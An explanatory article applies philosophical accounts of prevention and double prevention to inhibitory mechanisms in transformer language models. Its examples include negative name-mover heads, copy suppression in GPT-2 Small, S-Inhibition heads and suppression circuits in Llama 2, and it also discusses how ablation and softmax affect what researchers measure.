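# Prevention, inhibition and double prevention in neural network mechanisms

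## What prevention and double prevention are, and how a transformer can inhibit

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on data. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the parts of a trained network do, usually by altering one part and observing how the output changes. Many of the parts that researchers have described add something, such as carrying a name forward through a sentence or raising the score of a likely next word. Other parts inhibit, which means they lower a score or suppress another part's activity. The output then depends in some way on something that did not happen. Philosophers of causation have debated this kind of dependence, and several of their distinctions apply to neural networks.

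A prevents B when A stops B from happening, or lowers it, and B would otherwise have happened or been higher. A sprinkler running in an empty stone courtyard prevents no fire, because there would have been no fire without it. In double prevention, A prevents B, and B would have prevented C, so C happens. B is then the intermediate preventer.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy in a fighter as her only escort. A pilot called Enemy comes up to shoot her down. Billy spots him, pulls the trigger and destroys his plane, and the bombing goes ahead. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have shot Suzy down and there would have been no bombing. With a bar-ended line for "stops", the case looks like this:

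Billy's shot (A) ⊣ Enemy's attack (B) ⊣ the bombing (C)

Hall draws the case with a few more nodes, as a diagram of "neurons" that fire or stay silent, with one kind of line for stimulation and another for inhibition. He calls the name merely picturesque, since the diagrams stand for events of any kind. The neurons in the middle of his diagram are silent. Billy's dogfight may take place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices it, and no physical process connects the dogfight to her. Hall polled people informally and found that they differ a good deal over whether Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing. Theories of causation differ on this too.

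*Double Prevention and Powers* (Mumford and Anjum, 2009) describes a sprinkler system that corrodes, so that when a small fire starts, no water comes and the building burns down. The corrosion prevented the sprinklers from stopping the fire. The paper also discusses causation by absence, the claim that an effect can be caused by something not happening or not being present. For example, lack of water kills a plant, and lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. Double prevention also depends on an absence, which in the sprinkler case is the absence of water. Absences are easier to study inside a neural network, because an inactive unit still has a value, typically zero, that an experimenter can change.

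A claim of double prevention contains two claims about what would have happened, and either can be false. Mumford and Anjum borrow a billiard-table case from the philosopher David Lewis. Balls 1 and 2 collide, which keeps ball 1 from hitting ball 3, and ball 3 rolls on to hit ball 4. If an obstruction stood between ball 1 and the place where it would have met ball 3, both collisions would still happen, but the first would no longer prevent anything that threatened the second. A record of the collisions would be the same in both cases, so it could not show whether double prevention had occurred.

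Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, distinguishes cases of double prevention by whether the intermediate preventer had already begun preventing. When someone pulls the trigger of a cocked gun, the trigger moves a catch that has been holding back a spring. Skow calls this interrupting double prevention. In the bomber case, Enemy never began to hold Suzy back, so the case is an example of what Skow calls blocking.

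The other is between double prevention and preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and prevents a backup from doing so. In Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's rock prevents something that would have produced the effect, whereas Billy's shot in the bomber case prevents something that would have stopped it. The bombing would therefore fail without Billy's shot, but the bottle would break even without Suzy's throw.

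### From tokens to scores

A transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function then turns them into probabilities.

In between, each position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token at that position, and every layer adds to it:

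new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of simple units that works on one position at a time. The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Much of the research on inhibition used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer deletes it.

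An attention head reads from earlier positions in the text (and the current one) and writes the result at the current one. Elhage and colleagues split its work into two parts that one can study separately. The QK part, named for "query" and "key", compares the current position with each position it can read from and gives each a weight; the weights are positive and sum to 1. The OV part, for "output" and "value", fixes what the head writes if it reads from a given position. If A(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x(j) is the stream at j, the head adds to position i the sum over j of

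A(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j)

where W_O and W_V are matrices of learned weights. "Attending" to a word means no more than giving its position a large A.

At the end, the model computes each token's logit by multiplying the final stream entry by entry with a stored direction for that token and adding up the products. The better the stream and the direction line up, the higher the logit. Because the stream is a sum of the components' outputs, each component also contributes one term to the logit, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. We can therefore say that a particular head added 2 to a token's logit or subtracted 2 from it.

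A feature is a direction or learned unit inside a network that stands for one recognisable property of the input or output. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes may be heads, whole MLP blocks, single neurons or features. This choice greatly affects the size of the search. The models they studied have between 234 and 1,188 components when counted as heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes when counted as MLP neurons. The choice also affects what inhibition a researcher can see. If one neuron in a block raises a logit and another lowers it, a researcher who treats the block as a single node sees only the net result.

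### How one part can hold back another

The simplest way for a head to inhibit a token is to add a vector to the stream that points away from that token's output direction, which lowers the token's logit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two heads that do this in GPT-2 Small. They were studying how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Several heads, called Name Movers, attend to a name and raise its logit, while the two Negative Name Movers attend to a name and lower its logit. The direction need not belong to an output token. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that read something from the stream and write its negative back in, which would clear it before later layers could use it.

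A component can also draw attention away from a position. In the same sentence, the heads that Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads write into the stream at the last position, where the Name Movers compute their queries. This makes the two positions of "John" match those queries less well. The Name Movers' attention weights must sum to 1, so weight moves from "John" to "Mary". The logit of "John" ends up lower because the Name Movers mostly no longer raise it, not because anything lowers it directly.

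The third way works through a threshold. A simple unit in an MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is above zero and zero otherwise. Suppose that a unit has a weight of +2 from feature P, a weight of −3 from feature Q, and a constant of −1. With P at 1 and Q at 0 the sum is 1, and the unit is active. With both at 1 the sum is −2, and the unit outputs nothing. If that unit would have lowered the score of some answer, Q has double-prevented the suppression's effect and the answer keeps its score. (GPT-2 and many later models use a smooth curve instead of a sharp threshold, so "silent" there means close to zero.)

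These mechanisms differ in what remains after inhibition. When a head writes against a direction, both contributions enter the sum and one partly cancels the other. Mumford and Anjum picture causes in general this way, as arrows of different lengths, with a radiator pulling a room towards warmth and a draught pulling it towards cold. A silenced unit fits Hall's diagrams better, because the middle of the chain is an absence. Attention is an intermediate case, since a head that shifts its attention from one word to another still writes, but about the second word.

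They also behave differently when a researcher removes the inhibitor. Cancellation in a sum is proportional, so removing a contribution of −2 raises the sum by 2. With a threshold, removing an inhibitor may not change the output at all. If the unit above has a second inhibiting feature R, also with weight −3 and value 1, the sum is −5. Removing only Q raises the sum to −2, which still leaves the unit silent, even though Q alone would also have been enough to silence it.

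### Removing a part and measuring the change

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else to see what changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses 0 at every position. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, computed separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input drawn at random.

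Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because its results were noisy and because 0 is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Mean ablation removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant, so it can hide constant inhibition. If a head subtracts 1 from a certain token's logit on every input, zero ablation raises that logit by 1 and reveals the head's effect. Mean ablation replaces −1 with an average of −1, so the head appears to do nothing.

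The choice of ablation method can change a result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation but in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. Li and Subramani, by contrast, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and their conclusions held. So the choice does not always matter, but one cannot tell in advance whether it will.

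Besides choosing the replacement value, an experimenter must decide how far the change may spread. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the total effect of changing a component as the change in the output once all later components have recomputed their values. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter holds every other component at its original value. In an example adapted from theirs, a component contributes 3 to the output, and a later one reads that contribution and writes −3, so the output is 0. If the experimenter sets the first component to 0 and lets the second recompute, the second also writes 0, so the output stays at 0 and the total effect is 0. If the experimenter instead holds the second at −3, the output drops to −3, so the direct effect is −3.

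The gap also appears outside toy cases. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that continue ordered series (Monday, then Tuesday), scored one head on four behaviours. Continuing a series scored 27% by total effect, well ahead of the other three. It scored 6.5% by indirect effect, which counts only what passes through later components, and ranked behind two of the others.

Ablating an inhibitor raises the score of the answer it holds back, whereas ablating a part that helps an answer lowers that answer's score. Wang and colleagues found the Negative Name Movers this way. When they replaced what those heads sent directly to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" increased.

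### What softmax does to rivals

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Each token's probability therefore depends on the logits of all the others. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) gives the example of "All's fair in love and", which a model may tend to complete by repeating "love" when the right word is "war". The paper describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of such repeated words. In a made-up vocabulary of three tokens, the logits might be 5 for "love", 4 for "war" and 2 for a third token.

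| Token | At the start | 2 taken from "love" | 2 added to both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | logit 5, probability 0.71 | logit 3, probability 0.24 | logit 5, probability 0.24 |
| "war" | logit 4, probability 0.26 | logit 4, probability 0.67 | logit 6, probability 0.67 |
| third token | logit 2, probability 0.04 | logit 2, probability 0.09 | logit 4, probability 0.09 |

The last two columns have the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A number added to every logit cancels out in the division. If we centre the logits by subtracting their mean, as McGrath and colleagues do, both columns become 0, 1 and −1. We therefore can't tell from the output alone whether a component suppressed "love" or promoted everything else, and have to look inside the model at what the component wrote.

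When the head lowers the logit for "love", it prevents the output "love". The same act is double prevention with respect to the output "war", because the head stops a high logit for "love" from keeping the probability of "war" down. The head need not have anything to do with "war" in particular. The probabilities of "war" and the third token both rise by a factor of about 2.56, and "war" becomes the most likely output because it was already ahead of the third token.

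The rivals gain more when the intermediate preventer was stronger. If "love" had started with a logit of 0, its probability would have been under 0.02. Subtracting 2 from that logit would have raised the probability of "war" only from about 0.87 to 0.88, even though the head would have written exactly the same thing. Similarly, when the obstruction is on the billiard table, the first event is the same but has almost nothing left to prevent.

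Whether a researcher finds double prevention also depends on what they measure. The logit of "war" is 4 both before and after the suppression, so the logit alone shows no double prevention, but the token's probability rises substantially. However, probability is a poor guide to a component's effect when it is already near 0 or 1. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, points out that logits can expose components that demote an answer, while after softmax a demoted answer and an average one may both have probabilities near 0. At the other extreme, *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a gain of less than one percentage point, takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit.

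Subtracting 2 from a token's logit affects its odds more consistently than its probability. The odds are the token's probability divided by the total probability of all other tokens, and the subtraction always divides them by e², or about 7.4. For "love", the odds fall from 2.39 to 0.32.

Many experiments instead use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 in favour of the right name on Wang and colleagues' sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this measure because raising both names' logits equally doesn't change it, and because a component that subtracts 1 from the wrong name's logit always increases it by 1, whatever the starting point. In the three-token example, the difference between "war" and "love"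 goes from −1 to +1. This increase of 2 reflects the help to "war", but it would have been the same if the head had added 2 to the logit of "war" and left "love" alone.

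## Attention heads that lower the score of the token they attend to

Telling whether a head lowers the wrong name's score or raises the right one's requires looking at which word the head attends to and what it writes. Wang and colleagues examined both for the Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers.

### Two heads that write against the right name

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification. Each sentence names two people in its first clause, and in the second clause one of them gives something to the other. The next word should be the indirect object, so if John gives Mary a drink, it should be "Mary". Picking the name that has appeared only once gives the right answer. The researchers filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the names. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3%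 of the sentences, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" introduces a procedure called path patching to find the heads that act directly on the output. Each sentence is paired with another from the same template that has three unrelated names. For one head at a time, the procedure replaces the head's direct contribution to the final logits with its contribution on the other sentence, while holding the remaining heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell a good deal when this was done to any of three heads, the Name Movers. It rose for the two Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.

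The weights of these heads support the same conclusion. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through a head's OV part as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the five highest logits, and all three Name Movers score above 95%. For the two negative heads, the researchers first reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so a high score means that the head strongly lowers the name's logit. The negative copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

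The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have a fairly large effect on the task. The full circuit that Wang and colleagues propose has 26 heads and reaches an average logit difference of 3.10 with the rest of the model's heads knocked out. Without the negative heads it reaches 4.07, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.6. This is ordinary prevention, because the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", would have been higher without the two heads.

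It is odd that training leaves such heads in place. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model to "hedge", lowering its confidence to reduce the loss from its mistakes. Their sentences could not test this guess very well, because the favoured name was nearly always right, so a head that lowered its score could only look harmful.

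### Copy suppression, step by step

McDougall and colleagues instead studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary text, using OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They call the head's behavior copy suppression and describe it in three steps, which the text "All's fair in love and" illustrates.

First, at the word "and", components in layers before the head add to the residual stream a vector that lines up with the output direction for "love", a word already in the text. Researchers can see this by multiplying the unfinished stream by the output directions, as though the model stopped there, a method called the logit lens. Second, head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. Its QK part gives a high score to positions whose token matches the one the stream currently predicts, so most of the attention goes back to "love". Third, the OV part writes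 a vector that points away from the output direction for "love", which lowers the logit of "love". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, that the model completes the phrase with a second "love" when they ablate head 10.7. Head 11.10 works the same way, to a lesser extent.

Ordinary web text also contains many examples. In a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the model gives a high score to a third "Adobe" where the next word is "passwords". In a passage about a university in Beijing, it gives a high score to another "Beijing". In both cases the head lowers the score of the repeated word, which raises the probability of the word that actually follows.

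To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of completions on which head 10.7 had the greatest effect, which together account for half of its benefit to the loss. They sampled from these and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met a condition for each step:

- a token from the text was among the ten that the stream most strongly predicted on entering the head;
- that token was one of the two that the head attended to most;
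- it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sample met all three.

The second step matters to whether the head counts as a preventer, because it makes the head attend strongly to a word mainly when the model is already predicting it. The head therefore mostly lowers scores that are already high. A head that lowered the score of every earlier word would usually have nothing to prevent, like the sprinkler in the empty courtyard. Because the head depends on the prediction in this way, if a researcher removes whatever was predicting "love", head 10.7 also lowers the score of "love" by less, which is one source of self-repair.

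### What the percentages measure

Three figures carry most of the case for copy suppression, and each answers a different question.

The first concerns the OV part alone. McDougall and colleagues fed the head each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, as if it were the only thing the head attended to, and computed what the head would add to every token's logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. This result depends only on the weights, so it doesn't show what the head does on real text, where the stream at each position also holds information about the surrounding words. On OpenWebText, when the head at one position gave more than 10% of its attention to an earlier position, the token at that earlier position was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

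The head often lowers the score of a closely related token more than that of the attended token itself. When it attends to "prisons", it may lower "prison" most, and when it attends to "Wrap", it may lower "wrapping" most. The researchers suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better name. The tokens the head suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "that".

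The second figure concerns the QK part. They set the query to the output direction of one token, as if the stream predicted only that token, and asked which token in the vocabulary would draw the most attention. For 95.72% of tokens, the answer was the token itself. But a head that merely looked for an earlier copy of the current word might also pass this test, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to encode an input token and to score it as an output. When they repeated the test using the token's input code as the query, the match was much weaker, so the head responds more to what the model is predicting than to the current word.

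Neither figure measures how much of the head's behaviour on real text comes from this mechanism. To measure that, the researchers ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. The head writes a vector for each position it attends to, and they kept only the part of that vector that lowers the logit of the token at that position, replacing the rest (the OV restriction). They also kept only the vectors from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was most strongly predicting, and replaced the others with their average values (the QK restriction).

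They compared outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original distribution over next tokens and Q the distribution after the ablation, this is the sum over all tokens of

p · log(p/q)

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

1 − D(restricted head) / D(head fully mean-ablated)

where D is the average KL divergence from the original model, and both ablations change only what the head sends directly to the output. If mean-ablating the head moved the output by 0.100, say, and restricting it to copy suppression moved it by 0.023, the mechanism would explain 77%. The measured value was 76.9%, and the figure depends on what one restricts and how one measures the change.

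| What remains of head 10.7 | How the change is measured | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| OV restriction only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| QK restriction only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The last two rows differ because the head harms the prediction almost as often as it helps. Errors in the two directions cancel when one averages the changes in loss, but add up when one ignores the sign. The copy suppression account does best in the 1% of completions where removing the head changes the output most, explaining 88.1% of the KL divergence there.

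Many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half of their effect under the same restrictions, though none scores as high as head 10.7, so a high share is less distinctive than it sounds. The QK restriction also only selects which words count, and it keeps the head's original attention weights without explaining where they came from. When the researchers recomputed the attention from the predicted token's output direction alone, the share fell to 25%, and corrections for related word forms, among other things, raised it to 61%. *All's Fair in Love and Love* names this as the project's main limitation. Something else in the stream steers the head's attention, and the researchers don't know what it is. The evidence for the third step of the mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence for the second.

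### Anti-induction

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head attends to B and raises its logit. In a 2022 study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues also found heads that attend to B in the same way but lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

Copy suppression would produce anti-induction without a separate mechanism. An induction head in an earlier layer predicts B, which is already in the text, and a copy-suppressing head in a later layer attends to B and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues scored the heads of several models on both behaviours, using repeated strings of random tokens for anti-induction and the sentences about names for copy suppression. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small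 on each. This correlation doesn't show that every anti-induction head works by copy suppression. Wang and colleagues had earlier given GPT-2 Small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and found that its negative heads lowered the logit of the correct next token. Random strings contain no names or grammar, so the effect of these heads on "Mary" can't be specific to indirect objects.

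*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" for backward copying, in which a repeated cue leads the model to predict the token that came before it. The paper lists copy-suppression heads separately.

How a head should be described depends on whether its suppression is general or selective. When a prompt contains a false statement, a model can complete it by repeating the falsehood or by giving the true answer from its training. Earlier work had found heads that favour the true answer and suggested that they suppress the false one. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) compared this explanation with the possibility that the heads suppress any copying from the prompt, in which case they should also suppress a correct answer that appears there. The results favour general copy suppression, since strengthening the heads can inhibit correct facts too.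 A researcher who tested such heads only on prompts with false statements could easily conclude that they promote truth, just as the sentences about Mary and John made head 10.7 look like an obstacle.

### Negative heads in other models

Most of the detailed work on these heads dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns GPT-2 Small, a very small model by present standards. McDougall and colleagues also ran their QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly lowered the score of the correct name in the indirect object task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models. They had no step-by-step account of the mechanism in these larger models.

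Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a negative head in GPT-2 Medium that helps with the task. Head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowers its logit. In path patching, it was the most important head for the logit difference. Its queries come from a mostly different set of earlier heads than those that guide the Name Movers, which may explain why it attends to a different name. In GPT-2 Small, negative heads and Name Movers both tend to attend to the correct name.

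Heads 10.7 and 19.1 both lower the score of the token they attend to. If that token is the right answer, the head prevents a better prediction, but if it is a rival of the right answer, such as "love" when the answer is "war", the head is a double preventer. A head's causal role therefore depends on where it attends as well as on its OV weights.

Merullo and colleagues tested this directly with a second task, in which the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 is nearly idle on this task. It puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and accounts for about 1% of the logit difference. The researchers forced it to split its attention evenly between the two wrong colours, without intervening to raise the score of the right one, and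 accuracy rose to 78.1%. When they also redirected three of the model's inhibition heads, which steer the attention of the heads that copy the answer, accuracy reached 93.7%.

*Forbidden Facts* studies Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023, the largest models in this group. Each prompt asks for a one-word answer to a factual question but forbids one word. The odds of the correct answer are more than 1,000 times lower when that answer is forbidden than when a wrong one is. The researchers split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components and swapped their outputs between the two kinds of prompt. Swapping the outputs of 35 components, 28 of them attention heads, was enough to reproduce the whole suppression. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions required 36 and 34, although they have many more components in total.

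The most important of these heads resemble head 10.7. The top ten give the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, against 0.86% for the other heads. Relative to the logits of other tokens, the OV part of a top-ten head changes the logit of a token it receives by −1.22 on average, compared with +0.12 for the other heads, so the top heads tend to lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. They also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer. This would be expected if a prediction of the word draws their attention, as in the second step of copy suppression.

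The resemblance is only partial. The head that ranked first gives 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, but another of the 35 gives it only 0.04%, and a third head, outside the group, attends to the word and suppresses it more than the second does. The researchers could not fully work out the attention mechanism of even one suppressing head. In GPT-2 Small, two heads do most of the lowering by roughly the same mechanism, while in Llama 2 a few dozen parts do it in different ways. The Llama 2 case also involves an instruction, which the GPT-2 cases do not.

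More recent evidence on instructions of this kind is limited. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that tell a model to avoid a concept with prompts that simply mention it. Its hypothesis was that the instruction would increase attention to the concept generally, but average attention fell slightly. Attention rose in a few middle-layer heads, most of all in head 4 of layer 14, where it increased by 0.068. Attention weights alone don't show whether those heads lower any token's score. Campregher and colleagues report that heads in larger models are more specialised and that their behaviour depends on the subject of the prompt. Both findings are more consistent with the Llama 2 results than with a single head that suppresses copies of almost everything.

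### Why such heads might form

McDougall and colleagues set out three possible reasons why training produces negative heads, and describe all of them as speculative.

One explanation is that the heads reduce overconfidence, a more general version of the hedging idea. Suppose a model raises its probability for a token from 99% to 99.9%. If that token comes next, the loss falls by only about 0.009. If some other token comes next, its probability has dropped to about a tenth of what it was, and the loss rises by about 2.3. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than 99.6% of the time, so a part that reduces very high scores could be useful.

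The measurements fit this explanation to some extent. Most heads make GPT-2 Small's output more concentrated on a few tokens, while head 10.7 spreads it out more than any other head does. The head also reduces overconfidence in the paper's calibration plot, which compares the model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right. (According to one sentence in the same appendix, removing the head makes the model under-confident, but this contradicts the plot and the result on spread, so it is probably a slip.) But a head that lowers the scores of wrong guesses would have this effect on calibration whatever the reason it formed. The researchers propose checking whether the head helps most where the model is already almost certain, and the names task gives some reason for doubt. The right name there has an average probability of 49%, far below the range where more confidence stops helping,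 although the negative heads themselves lower that figure.

Another possibility is that negative heads form to suppress bad copies after a model has learned to copy. Once a word such as "Beijing" has appeared, it is more likely to appear again, so early in training a model can improve its predictions by copying words from the text with little regard for where they belong. If so, models saved during training should show copying before negative heads appear.

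In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training on the indirect object task. Early in training, the models temporarily preferred the repeated name to the correct one. The 160-million-parameter model picked the correct name only 31.7% of the time at its worst, around step 2,000 of 143,000, even though its loss on general text fell throughout. Nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights all had the same dip.

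The researchers selected heads that seemed to be raising the repeated name's score and replaced each one's output with its average on sentences without a repeated name. The logit difference improved in all four models, by 0.18 to 0.80. When they changed which name these heads received from the position of the first mention, the heads' contribution moved to the new name, which is good evidence that they copy. Early in training, the head that lowers the repeated name's score in the finished 160-million-parameter model did almost nothing. It gave that name's second mention less than 1% of its attention, and its suppression grew only as performance recovered. Putting the finished head's weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought, depending on the model's size.

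The copying theory predicts this order of events. The transplant gives it some further support, because the finished head was useful as soon as there was copying for it to suppress. These results don't rule out the overconfidence theory, because a model that copies too freely is overconfident about the words it copies. Dahiya and Blondin chose their head because it lowers the score of the wrong name, which makes it more like head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium than like head 10.7.

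The remaining theory is that negative heads formed to cancel the model's initial tendency to predict the same word twice in a row. GPT-2 has this tendency because it uses the same matrix for input and output, which lines up the code for the current token with that token's own output direction. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found are in models with a shared matrix. However, Pythia has separate matrices and still has negative heads, so sharing can't be necessary, though it may make the heads stronger. The weak suppression of function words is compatible with all three theories.

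*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in much smaller networks that only sort lists. The copying and suppressing heads there work in parallel, so the suppressing head never receives the copying head's output and can't be cleaning up a bad copy. It makes small adjustments to what the copying head does, which is closer to calibration than to correction. The suppressing head also started out as a copying head, and it covered a smaller and smaller share of the vocabulary during training before it switched to suppression. McDougall and colleagues warn that what a head does in the finished model may differ from the reason it formed, and here the change of role is visible in the training record.

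## Double prevention and self-repair in GPT-2 Small

Head 10.7 lowers a token's score directly, by writing against that token's output direction. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the names task also includes four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which inhibit mainly by changing where other heads attend. The S stands for the subject of the second clause, "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The S-Inhibition Heads keep the Name Movers from attending to "John" and copying it to the output, where it would compete with "Mary".

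### From the repeated name to the Name Movers

The chain starts at the second "John". Two Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend from there to the first "John". Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend instead to the token just after the first "John", using information from two earlier heads that copy information about each token to the next position. Where the Duplicate Token Heads and induction heads attend depends on where "John" first appeared, so their outputs can carry information about that position.

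At the last word, "to", the S-Inhibition Heads give the second "John" 51% of their attention on average and pick up information from that position, which then enters the Name Movers' queries.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, this time replacing each head's contribution to the Name Movers' queries rather than to the logits. The logit difference fell significantly when they did this for each of the four S-Inhibition Heads. When they replaced all four contributions at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

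Two kinds of information could have this effect. A token signal identifies the name, so that the Name Movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal identifies the place of the first "John", so that they avoid that place whatever name stands there. To separate the two, the researchers altered the sentences and transplanted the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from the altered sentences into the original ones. Swapping the two names in the first clause reverses the position signal and keeps the token signal. Replacing the names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. If Mary becomes the giver, both signals are reversed. The model's average logit difference in favour of the right name was then:

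| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the token signal halves the model's preference for "Mary", while reversing the position signal makes the model prefer "John". The six values are close to the sum

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows of the table. The mean error is 7% of the original logit difference.

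The position signal seems to come from the Duplicate Token Heads and the induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that carried an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8%. The signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", because outputs from sentences with a longer opening worked equally well as long as that distance stayed the same. The researchers did not work out how the induction heads, which elsewhere raise a token's logit, supply information about position.

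If the inhibition depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should disrupt it. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", though the researchers did not trace the rest of the mechanism in these passages.

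### Two routes to the right name

Moving attention away from "John" helps "Mary" in two ways, which a small calculation can separate. Suppose a Name Mover adds 5 to a name's logit per unit of attention, and without inhibition would give 0.4 of its attention to "John", 0.4 to "Mary" and 0.2 to other words. The S-Inhibition Heads lower the weight on "John" to 0.1. Softmax divides the freed 0.3 among the other positions in proportion to their existing weights, so the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.6 and the weight on the other words rises to 0.3.

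The Name Mover now adds 0.5 to the logit of "John" instead of 2, and 3 to the logit of "Mary" instead of 2. The logit difference rises from 0 to 2.5. Of this, 1.5 comes from "John" not being copied, which is double prevention: the S-Inhibition Heads prevent the copying of "John", and that copying would have kept down the probability of "Mary". The remaining 1 is ordinary promotion, because the Name Mover writes more of the right name into the stream. (The extra attention to "Mary" does itself depend on the removal of a competitor, in this case a competitor for attention.)

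How much of the help is double prevention depends on where the freed attention goes. If "Mary" had held little of the remaining weight, most of the freed attention would have gone to other words, and nearly all the help would have come from the absence of "John". The measurements in the table above can't show the size of each effect because the logit difference combines them, but recording the two names' logits separately would.

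The double prevention claim also requires that the Name Movers would have copied "John" without the inhibition. When both signals are reversed, they do attend to the first "John" and copy it. However, reversing the signals does more than remove the inhibition, because a reversed signal also pushes attention away from "Mary". None of the six conditions removes the position signal completely. The fitted sum gives a logit difference of 0 when P and T are both 0, so the model would favor neither name, but this is an extrapolation. Path patching provides better evidence, because it replaced the signal with one from unrelated names and attention to "John" still rose.

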